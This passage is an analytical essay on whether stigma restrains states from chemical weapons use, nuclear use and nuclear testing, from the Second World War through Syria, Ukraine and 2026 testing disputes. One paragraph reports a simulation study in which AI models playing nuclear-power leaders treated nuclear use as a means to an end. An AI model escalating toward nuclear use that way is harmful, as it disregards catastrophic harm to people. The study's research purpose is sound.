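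During the war, Roosevelt combined moral condemnation with threats. In June 1942, after reports that Japan was gassing Chinese troops, his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942) promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it continued. In June 1943 he said that civilized opinion had outlawed such weapons and that the United States would "under no circumstances" use them first. British Official Wireless' *Gas Warfare* reported that the same declaration promised full and swift retaliation against any Axis power that used them.

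Some of his generals disagreed. In November 1943 the United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days while capturing the Pacific atoll of Tarawa. Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas, arguing that Japan could not retaliate against an enemy that controlled the air. The army's planners refused because Germany might respond with gas of its own, and the Allies were about to land a vulnerable army on the French coast.

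That objection disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan about 7,500, and Japanese aircraft could no longer deliver gas against Americans outside the home islands. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and bunkers. Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the army in the Pacific, and John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, supported him. General Joseph Stilwell pointed out that no treaty bound the United States, and added that "the stigma of using it on the civilian population can be avoided" by attacking only military targets.

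Army planners treated stigma as a practical obstacle. The army's staff proposed "a program of education" to persuade Americans that gas was no worse than flamethrowers or napalm. Another army report considered whether the government could stage an incident to justify using gas, and concluded that it probably could not keep the deception secret for long. The army would not have needed such schemes for an ordinary weapon. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied to Marshall that Roosevelt had ruled out first use. Leahy had told Roosevelt a year earlier that gas and germ warfare would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of".

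It is less clear that stigma decided the matter. Marshall apparently never took his proposal to President Harry Truman, and he described gas as useful rather than necessary. The navy and the air force thought high explosive did more damage for the same weight, and both preferred to keep bombing. In August the atomic bomb gave Truman another way to end the war. The invasion of Japan, where the army most wanted gas, never took place.

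Public disapproval was also weakening. After Tarawa, about three-quarters of Americans opposed using gas first, but by mid-1945 nearly 40 per cent supported using it. American Heritage concludes that the damage to American prestige would have outweighed the military gain that summer, but that Truman might have agreed to use gas if the war had lasted into the winter. Stigma was therefore the main remaining obstacle for about three months, and that period ended before the pressure to use gas peaked.

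### Japan: a holdout that chose its victims

Japan had been making gas in secret since 1929 on Okunoshima, an island near Hiroshima, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. After the surrender, American investigators questioned senior Japanese officers. US Army Forces, Pacific's *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946) describes two opposite policies.

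In China, Japanese forces used gas at Xuzhou and Hankou in 1938. Field Marshal Shunroku Hata, who commanded them, told the investigators that headquarters in Tokyo had approved his request for tear gas and sneezing gas. Every officer they interviewed denied using anything deadlier, and the army officers argued that these two were not poison gases under international law because they caused no deaths or permanent injuries. But a top-secret Japanese army document that the Americans had captured describes Chinese soldiers suffocating in the "special toxic smoke". Chinese records also contain accusations that Japan used mustard gas and phosgene, with attacks continuing until May 1945.

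The Japanese army ordered its commanders not to use gas at all against the Americans and the British. As the war turned against Japan, the General Staff wanted to use it, especially in the Mariana Islands in 1944. Hideki Tojo, the prime minister, said he had forbidden this because of Japan's commitments under international law, the far greater American capacity to produce gas, and the vulnerability of Japan's crowded cities to retaliation from the air. That summer the army withdrew its gas munitions from front-line troops, fearing that a desperate unit might use them and provoke a response.

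Japan gassed Chinese soldiers but took great care not to use gas against the United States, although its arsenal and treaty status were the same in both cases. If shame or respect for the law had been the main restraint, it should have protected Chinese soldiers too. The United States, unlike China, could retaliate with gas. Tojo's appeal to international law is hard to believe, given what his army was doing in China and his fear of prosecution.

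Roosevelt's 1942 warning was meant to give China the protection it lacked, but he never carried out the threat. When reports of gas use continued, he and his advisers blamed local commanders, an interpretation that American Heritage accepts. But Hata testified that Tokyo had approved his use of gas.

Stigma affected what Japan was willing to admit. It denied using gas at Yichang in 1941, until an American reporter, Jack Belden, confirmed the Chinese claims, as TIME reported. But exposure had little effect on Japan. In May 1938 the League's Council had condemned its use of gas, and that September it had called for an investigation, but the attacks went on. After the war the Tokyo tribunal punished nobody for them. The historian Yuki Tanaka has speculated that Washington protected the culprits because it wanted to learn from Japan's germ warfare research, according to the Associated Press'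 *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*.

### Deterrence, unreadiness and stigma

Historians usually give three reasons why the main powers did not use gas against one another: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and armies were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the abhorrence helps to explain the other two. Armies were unready partly because moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming standard equipment. Fear of retaliation also needs explaining, since it did not stop the same governments from bombing each other's cities with incendiaries. On their account, stigma made leaders hesitate to use gas. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro instead compared gas with submarines and city bombing, and attributed the differences in restraint to the habits of each country's armed forces.

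The readiness argument is persuasive for 1939 but not for 1945. The Chemical Warfare Service had only about $1.5 million a year and some 500 soldiers until the mid-1930s, but in 1942 it received a billion dollars and had more than 60,000 employees. By the time Marshall made his case, the United States was thoroughly prepared.

The point about retaliation has another explanation. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s that "no gas" is a simple limit that enemies can recognise without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would require them to agree on how much and where. Two armies could keep to the simpler limit without feeling any shame about gas.

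Winston Churchill, for example, felt no stigma about using gas. In the summer of 1944, with German flying bombs falling on Britain, he asked his advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether to drench German cities with gas. He dismissed the moral objection as "fashion changing as she does between long and short skirts". His advisers replied that the aircraft would do more damage with ordinary bombs, and that Germany would probably retaliate by gassing England and perhaps Allied prisoners. Churchill gave way, grumbling that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Britain belonged to the Geneva Protocol, but his advisers gave military reasons for not using gas.

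Price and Tannenwald also cite wars in which they say one side refrained from using chemical weapons even though the other could not retaliate. One example is the American campaign against Japan, although the threat of German retaliation remained until May 1945. Another is Algeria, but the historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented French units using toxic gas there against fighters hiding in caves. A third is Vietnam, where American troops used tear gas on a large scale. These cases suggest that stigma was stronger against the lethal gases of the First World War than against milder agents, even when soldiers used the milder agents in confined spaces where they could kill.

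The argument over milder agents also shaped how the United States finally joined the Protocol. In the 1960s the US government maintained that the treaty did not cover tear gas or herbicides. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 for a resolution that rejected this view. President Richard Nixon had promised a few weeks earlier to resubmit the Protocol to the Senate, but the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee objected to his narrow interpretation. In 1974 President Gerald Ford resolved the dispute by keeping the interpretation but renouncing, as national policy, the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with exceptions such as rescuing pilots and controlling rioting prisoners. The Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously. American combat troops had left Vietnam by then, so the concession was easier to make than it would have been in 1966.

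### Members that broke the rule

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928. In October 1935 it attacked Ethiopia, which had also joined, and from that December Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and villagers. The League had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but these excluded oil, the product Italy most needed. The League added no penalty for the gas and lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Ethiopia's defeat.

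Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988. UN experts confirmed the use of gas in 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as responsible for the attacks until March 1986, and it never imposed sanctions for them. Western governments and the Soviet Union were helping Iraq and did not want Iran to win. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians.

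Price and Tannenwald find signs of a strengthening taboo even here. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed argued that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel, and that the Protocol would force soldiers to kill "the next savage race" they met instead of briefly blinding them. Neither Italy nor Iraq defended gas as humane. Iraq admitted nothing until the last year of the war, when it said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory. Iraq had therefore acknowledged the norm by the third of the four tests, which is whether a violator justifies itself in the norm's terms. But the argument that gas was no crueler than other weapons lasted longer than this account suggests. In 1945 Marshall told colleagues that gas was "no less inhumane than phosphorus and flame throwers".

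Price and Tannenwald are more convincing on the limits of the taboo. It began as a rule among states that considered themselves civilized, and it protected others less well. Italy claimed that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because they lived on "a civilized continent". Japan's conduct in China fits the same pattern. Deterrence could also explain the pattern, because people outside the "civilized" states usually could not retaliate, so we cannot use these cases to tell the two explanations apart.

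In January 1989, 149 states eventually responded to the attacks on Iran by meeting in Paris and condemning the use of chemical weapons, though they did not name Iraq. Four years later, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, possess or use these weapons, whatever their enemies do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects member states.

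### Syria

Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several Arab governments objected that the new treaty would take away their chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones, but none of them claimed a right to use gas. In July 2012, as an uprising against President Bashar al-Assad became a civil war, a Syrian spokesman said the government would never use chemical weapons against Syrians, only against a foreign attack.

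In August 2012 President Barack Obama declared that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". The first recorded attack came on 23 December 2012, in the city of Homs. On 21 August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The attack killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. Obama prepared air strikes but postponed them when Russia offered a deal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 October, and by August 2014 other countries had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

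Syria, a holdout, had given up an arsenal it valued within a year, but under the threat of bombing. Stigma helps explain why that threat was made. The war had already killed about 100,000 people, nearly all with conventional weapons, and no government had proposed air strikes over those deaths. The use of gas gave Washington a reason to threaten force, and Moscow could offer the removal of the chemical arsenal to save its ally. The Security Council approved the plan unanimously, though it could agree on little else about Syria.

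The attacks continued. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, built the fullest record of them. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) describes how the institute collected 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336. Each accepted attack had at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. The institute graded these attacks by the strength of the evidence, and the top grade required three reliable sources or confirmation by an international investigation. It attributed about 98 per cent of the attacks to the Assad government and the rest to the Islamic State group. By May 2020 it had raised the count to 349.

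The evidence is much stronger for some of these incidents than for others, and many of the reports came from groups working in rebel-held areas. International investigators set a stricter standard and had formally blamed the Syrian government for only nine attacks by the end of 2023. But they examined only a small selection of incidents, so the two figures do not conflict. The researchers suspect that their own total is too low, because in the first years of the war medical staff had little training in recognising gas.

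About 90 per cent of the attacks came after the one on Ghouta, and most used chlorine, partly as a substitute for sarin. Chlorine has ordinary uses such as purifying water, so the government could keep buying it after surrendering its sarin. It is also much less lethal, and an attack that killed few people was less likely to make international headlines. First responders and medical workers counted 188 deaths from chlorine and more than 5,000 injuries. So the diplomatic pressure of 2013 made the attacks less deadly but no less frequent. It also failed to remove all the sarin, which government forces used again in April 2017 in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

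Assad's forces kept using gas, according to Schneider and Lütkefend, because it served a wider strategy of punishing civilians until they abandoned the rebels or fled. The attacks in Idlib province support this, since a commander trying to stop a rebel advance would have chosen different targets. Between March and June 2015 the army was losing the province and badly needed air support, yet only three of its 58 helicopter chlorine attacks there hit places that the two sides were fighting over. Twenty-five hit places at least four settlements behind the front.

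In early 2018 the government used the same approach to retake Ghouta. Local responders counted more than 23,000 projectiles and only 19 chlorine attacks, but residents said fear of gas was everywhere because they remembered 2013. On 7 April a chlorine attack killed at least 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town in the area. Douma surrendered the next day. A member of its negotiating committee said people feared another attack and saw "the absence of any international deterrent".

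A taboo that others do not enforce may help whoever violates it. The special horror attached to gas may have made it more effective at terrorizing people, and when other countries condemned its use but did not act, victims may have concluded that nobody would protect them.

Writing in October, Price (2013) argued that the Ghouta attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides denied using gas and much of the world condemned it. *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* (E-International Relations) reports that many commentators agreed, and thought the norm had survived even though the threatened strikes never came and prosecutions seemed unlikely. The denials show that Assad's government thought an open admission would hurt it. But it kept issuing them through some 300 more attacks, so they are little evidence of how willing it was to use gas. The denials also helped Russia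 dispute each finding, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN-backed team that was assigning blame.

Force may have had more effect. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and it struck again with Britain and France after Douma. Schneider and Lütkefend credit these strikes with restoring deterrence, since they found no sarin attack after the first and no chlorine attack after the second. But chlorine attacks continued after the first strike, and by the summer of 2018 Assad had retaken most of the areas he had been gassing, so he also had less reason to continue. The stigma again helped to justify the strikes, which a conventional massacre would probably not have prompted.

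In April 2021, the members of the Convention suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any member. This was the one penalty Syria faced that did not rely on force, and it came after the attacks had largely stopped.

### Remaining holdouts and recent use

By 2025, 193 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. Egypt still ties its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons. North Korea denies having chemical weapons, although in 2017 assassins killed its leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. Because so few states remain outside the convention, most recent accusations concern members.

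In Ukraine the dispute is again partly about milder agents. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In 2024 and 2025 the OPCW found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from Ukrainian positions at the front, though it did not assign blame. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in July 2025 that Russian use had become widespread, and that troops used gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of the same. Russia has faced a small penalty, losing its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 vote. Its troops are using gas much as Marshall proposed in 1945, to make a dug-in enemy easier to kill by other means.

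In May 2025 the United States said that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before in its war against the Rapid Support Forces, a rival paramilitary group. It imposed sanctions but did not publish its evidence. Sudan's government, which belongs to the Convention, denied the charge and set up a committee to investigate.

Assad fled Syria in December 2024. Within three months the new government had received the head of the OPCW in Damascus and promised to destroy whatever remained of the chemical programme. Its leaders came from an armed Islamist movement and needed foreign governments to recognise them and lift sanctions. Like the rebels who signed Geneva Call's pledge on landmines, they had much to gain from renouncing a stigmatised weapon. The OPCW now believes there may be more than 100 sites to inspect, compared with the 27 that Assad's government declared.

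## Nuclear weapons: use, testing and possession

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them is bound by a general treaty ban on using the weapons, though some have promised not to use them against members of regional nuclear-free zones. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state fighting for its survival. All nine are therefore holdouts from a ban on use. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

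Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions, but very few since 1996, even though several never accepted the treaty against testing. More than 70 states have joined a treaty that bans possession of nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has given up its arsenal.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

The usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is deterrence, meaning that leaders fear retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called this account "either wrong or incomplete" and argued that a moral norm also restrained them. She relied on wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons. Britain did not use its own against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. She also pointed out that fear of nuclear weapons had not stopped China, North Vietnam, Argentina or Iraq from fighting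 states that had them. Perhaps they expected their opponents to feel unable to use the bomb.

The Korean War came before the norm against using nuclear weapons was settled. In late 1950, Chinese troops were driving the Americans back, and the United States had about 300 atomic bombs while the Soviet Union had only a handful. President Harry Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under "active consideration", and Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to object. Truman did not use the bomb, but his generals also saw few targets in Korea worth one and wanted to save their stock for a war in Europe.

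Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, thought the distinction between atomic and ordinary weapons was a mistake. That March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", according to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting. In 1955 he told reporters he saw no reason not to use such weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Eisenhower did not share the taboo, but he had to reckon with other people's, especially his allies', much as army planners had with gas in 1945. The Korean armistice of July 1953 came before he had to decide whether to use atomic weapons in the war.

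During the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland began planning to move nuclear weapons into South Vietnam for use at short notice. President Lyndon Johnson stopped the planning within days, which Westmoreland later wrote was a mistake. North Vietnam could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the case meets much of the first of the four tests, whether a holdout gave up something valuable. But Johnson refused partly because he feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea.

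There were also military doubts. In 1967 four scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, studied for the Pentagon whether tactical nuclear weapons would help in Southeast Asia. They found that the enemy offered few concentrated targets, and that replacing the bombing of the North would take some 3,000 weapons a year. They also warned that Moscow or Beijing might supply similar weapons to the guerrillas, who could attack crowded American bases. Dyson later recalled that the group did the study because an official's casual talk of using a nuclear weapon now and then had alarmed them. So an argument that looks purely military in the archives had a moral motive. This makes it harder to sort the documented reasons into military, political and normative constraints, as Tannenwald (2003) did in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*.

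Richard Nixon came closer than Johnson to considering the use of nuclear weapons. In April 1972 he told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than some of the options they were discussing. Kissinger replied that this would "just be too much". Nixon dropped the subject, and it is hard to know whether he was serious.

By the 1991 Gulf War, reluctance to use nuclear weapons had become habitual. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that they were not going to let that genie loose. Powell had the options studied anyway, and the study showed that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi division spread across the desert. President George H. W. Bush warned Iraq of the "strongest possible response"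 if it used chemical weapons, but he had privately decided against a nuclear response.

Tannenwald's cases begin with presidents who resented the norm and end with officials who barely considered breaking it, as we would expect if the taboo were strengthening. But American conventional weapons also improved greatly over those four decades. By 1991 the United States could destroy almost any target in Iraq without nuclear weapons, so it gave up the least by obeying the taboo in the war where the taboo seems strongest.

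### Taboo, tradition or deterrence

Defenders of the deterrence account reply that the Soviet Union could have retaliated on behalf of North Korea or North Vietnam, and that any use might have grown into a larger war. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Cold War leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike, even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The deterrence account explains relations between Washington and Moscow well, but Britain's restraint over the Falklands less well, though a nuclear attack over a few sparsely populated islands would have been absurd even without a taboo.

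The political scientist T. V. Paul offered another account in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He doubted that the word "taboo" fits, because people do not normally plan to do what they consider unthinkable, yet most nuclear states plan for nuclear war and several openly reserve the right to strike first. On his account, leaders weigh what they would gain from using the weapon against what they would lose, including their country's reputation. A state that used it would look reckless and cruel, and would set a precedent that others might follow, perhaps against it. Each year of non-use makes the tradition harder to break, because whoever breaks it will stand out more.

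The difference between these accounts matters in a desperate war. A leader under a taboo would not consider the weapon, whereas a leader following a tradition might decide that the stakes justified the disgrace. The evidence from Eisenhower, Westmoreland and Nixon fits Paul's weaker claim better, because all three considered using nuclear weapons. But Paul and Tannenwald are closer than they seem on how stigma affects holdouts. Fear for one's reputation is fear of stigma, and it can restrain a president who has no moral objection of his own.

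Russia's war in Ukraine again tested the norm against using nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 2022 Russia was losing ground to a country with no nuclear weapons and no ally bound by treaty to defend it. Vladimir Putin hinted at nuclear use, and American officials took this seriously enough to warn of "catastrophic consequences". In November China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and the G20, to which Russia belongs, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia did not use them. It could not easily ignore disapproval from China, its most important partner, but it had also called up 300,000 men and was able to stabilise the front without nuclear weapons.

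### What the public would accept

If ordinary people held a taboo against nuclear weapons, they should reject using them even when they work better than conventional weapons. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave about 750 Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory. The president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied only the chance that the conventional attack would succeed.

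In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave about 780 Americans a story modelled on the end of the Second World War. In the story, Iran attacks an American warship and kills 2,403 people, the toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 troops and stalls. It can march on Tehran and lose another 20,000 American lives, or it can try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, the country's second-largest city.

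| Choice put to respondents | Share preferring the strike |
|---|---|
| Syria: nuclear and conventional strikes each 90% likely to succeed | 19% chose nuclear |
| Syria: nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% chose nuclear |
| Syria: nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% chose nuclear |
| Iran: nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Iran: nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Iran: conventional bombing killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
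| Iran: nuclear strike, with a compromise peace as the alternative | 40% |

Americans have some aversion to nuclear weapons. Four in five avoided them when a conventional missile would work as well, and more people would support firebombing Mashhad with conventional bombs than dropping an atomic bomb on it. But this aversion gave way as the military advantage of nuclear weapons grew, and a taboo, by definition, would have held. Those who opposed a nuclear strike on Syria mostly worried that it would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, a concern closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to moral horror.

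Tannenwald and others reply that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They argue that the taboo operates among presidents, generals and diplomats, who have thought about the consequences and would bear the responsibility. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) supports them. He studied declassified records of war games that senior American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found the players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the game was going badly. His records do not cover later generations of leaders. The reply also weakens the case for restraining governments through public shame, because if most voters would accept a nuclear strike, a president who wanted one would have little to fear from them.

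Later surveys have produced mixed results. In similar experiments published in 2022, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found substantial support for nuclear use in the United States, Britain, France and Israel when it offered a military advantage. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery revisited the Iran experiment in 2020 and found that support fell when the survey prompted people to think about the law protecting civilians. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells reported in 2021 that vivid information about what a nuclear explosion does to people also reduced support. Opinions formed in a few minutes at a computer are evidently easy to change, and in a real crisis a government seeking support would be trying to change them too.

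AI models appear less restrained about nuclear use than Pauly's officials. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns. The models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They treated nuclear use largely as a means to an end, and Payne found that the taboo did not impede escalation, though strategic nuclear attacks were rare. He did not run the same games with people, so the comparison with human players is loose.

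### Why the tests stopped

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

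Rusten (2026) explains in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that states that have signed a treaty must not act against its object and purpose while they wait to ratify it. Among these holdouts, the United States, China and Russia are therefore partly bound, while India, Pakistan and North Korea are not bound because they have not signed.

Supporters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty hoped from the beginning that it would work through stigma. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. Many governments thought the draft was weak. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026), the main argument for accepting it was that it would set a norm that could be used to stigmatise testing. Fewer than a dozen tests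 have taken place since then.

India is the most persuasive case of stigma restraining a state that never agreed to the rules. It tested five devices in May 1998, and Pakistan answered with its own tests the same month. The Security Council condemned both countries' tests, and the United States, Japan and others imposed sanctions. India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium on testing and have kept it ever since, without signing the test-ban treaty. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior defence scientist who had helped run the Indian tests, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb tested in 1998 had largely failed and that India needed to test again. The government rejected his account and did not resume testing.

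India therefore gave up something that one of its own experts valued. The penalty for testing was partly material. The United States had lifted most of its sanctions by the end of 2001, but in 2008 it agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology, and American law would normally end that trade if India tested. Stigma helps to explain why such a penalty existed, which in turn helps to explain why India complied.

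The larger powers gave up less when they stopped testing. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests by 1992 and the Soviet Union 715 by 1990, so their scientists had decades of data and could learn much of the rest from computer simulations. American officials have certified every year since 1996 that explosive tests are not technically necessary. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48 according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, but no president has resumed testing. This looks like a selection effect, with states adopting the restraint when it suited them.

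China's timing fits the same explanation. It had carried out only 45 tests when it stopped in 1996, and it was the last of the three to stop because its designers were still perfecting a warhead small enough for a mobile missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*. Since then, the halt has probably held China back more than the others. Rusten argues that China would gain the most from new tests because it has the least data, but that it is very unlikely to be the first to break the moratorium.

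China may be holding back from nuclear tests to avoid disgrace, or because testing would free the United States and Russia to resume their own. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, describes the moratoria as unilateral but reciprocal. Reciprocity, without any stigma, explains much of the restraint among the three large powers. It explains India's restraint less well, because Indian tests would hardly have prompted Washington or Moscow to test in response, though they might have prompted Beijing or Islamabad.

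### Testing since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and it was unclear whether Trump meant testing missiles or setting off nuclear explosions. The next day he told reporters, "With others doing testing I think it's appropriate to do so" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). On 2 November his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would be "non-critical explosions", which involve no nuclear chain reaction.

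Putin told his officials to prepare options for testing, and his spokesman said that Russia would test only if the United States did. Both presidents thus excused a possible breach by pointing to another country's. That acknowledges the norm, but two rivals who cared only about parity could say the same. The United States was less apologetic at the United Nations, where it voted for the first time against an annual resolution supporting the treaty and the moratorium. It cast the only vote against, while 168 states, including Russia and China, voted in favour.

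In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the shock by setting off the device inside a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. The organisation that monitors the treaty had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its instruments can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so it could not determine their cause. It cannot inspect the site unless the treaty takes effect.

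If DiNanno is right, China broke the norm and hid it. He said China hid the tests because its army "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". China called the charge a pretext for American testing and urged Washington to "uphold the global consensus on the ban on nuclear testing", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A false denial would be evidence that China feared disgrace, though it might equally have feared giving the United States a reason to test. The United States has also accused Russia of very small secret tests. If both accusations are true, the norm seems to have made tests smaller and rarer without ending them.

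Spaulding (2026) noted in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that on 14 January 2026 the world's current period without a nuclear test, counted from North Korea's test in September 2017, became the longest since 1945. That record is wrong if the charge that China tested in 2020 is true.

The United States is not known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since Trump's order. In May 2026 Wright said there was no need for one but acknowledged that the president could still order it (Salem, 2026, *Wright*). On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration wanted the United States and China to let each other visit their nuclear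 sites.

So far, this restraint is weak evidence of stigma. The United States would need at least 36 months to prepare a contained underground test, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), so it could not have carried one out by now even if it had started at once. Domestic opposition is better evidence. The legislature of Nevada, where the tests would take place, had voted unanimously to support the moratorium, and 75 per cent of Americans backed a global moratorium in a 2024 survey cited by the Arms Control Association. Even so, Washington's official position is getting weaker. In explaining its vote, the United States said that it "is not currently pursuing" ratification (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026).

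### The campaign against possession

The law on owning nuclear weapons has long favoured the states that got them first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepts five owners for the time being, in return for a promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, and forbids all other members to acquire the weapons. The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Sauer and Reveraert point out that this arrangement stigmatises North Korea for joining the owners without permission. It also makes ownership by the five look like a privilege.

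Campaigners for a new treaty wanted governments, which had usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence and stability, to discuss the people the weapons burn and irradiate. In 2007 several groups founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons on the model of the landmine campaign. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and the environment. The focus on these effects gave states without nuclear weapons a reason to speak, because fallout and famine would reach them too.

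On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans developing, testing, owning, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, which makes nuclear deterrence illegal for members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the only vote against. Like the sponsors of the landmine ban, the treaty's supporters preferred keeping the rule strict to weakening it so that the great powers would join.

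Sauer and Reveraert defend this strategy against the objection that nobody can disgrace the powerful. They borrow Anne Harrington's argument that nuclear weapons are powerful partly because people treat them as powerful, and that governments have made a fetish of them. If the weapons' prestige comes from people's attitudes, people can take it away. The argument is stronger for some nuclear states than for others. As mayor of London, Boris Johnson wrote that a Britain without its nuclear submarines would become "a kind of military capon", meaning a castrated rooster. A change in opinion could remove this worry about status, but Pakistan would still fear India's larger army whatever anyone thought of the bomb.

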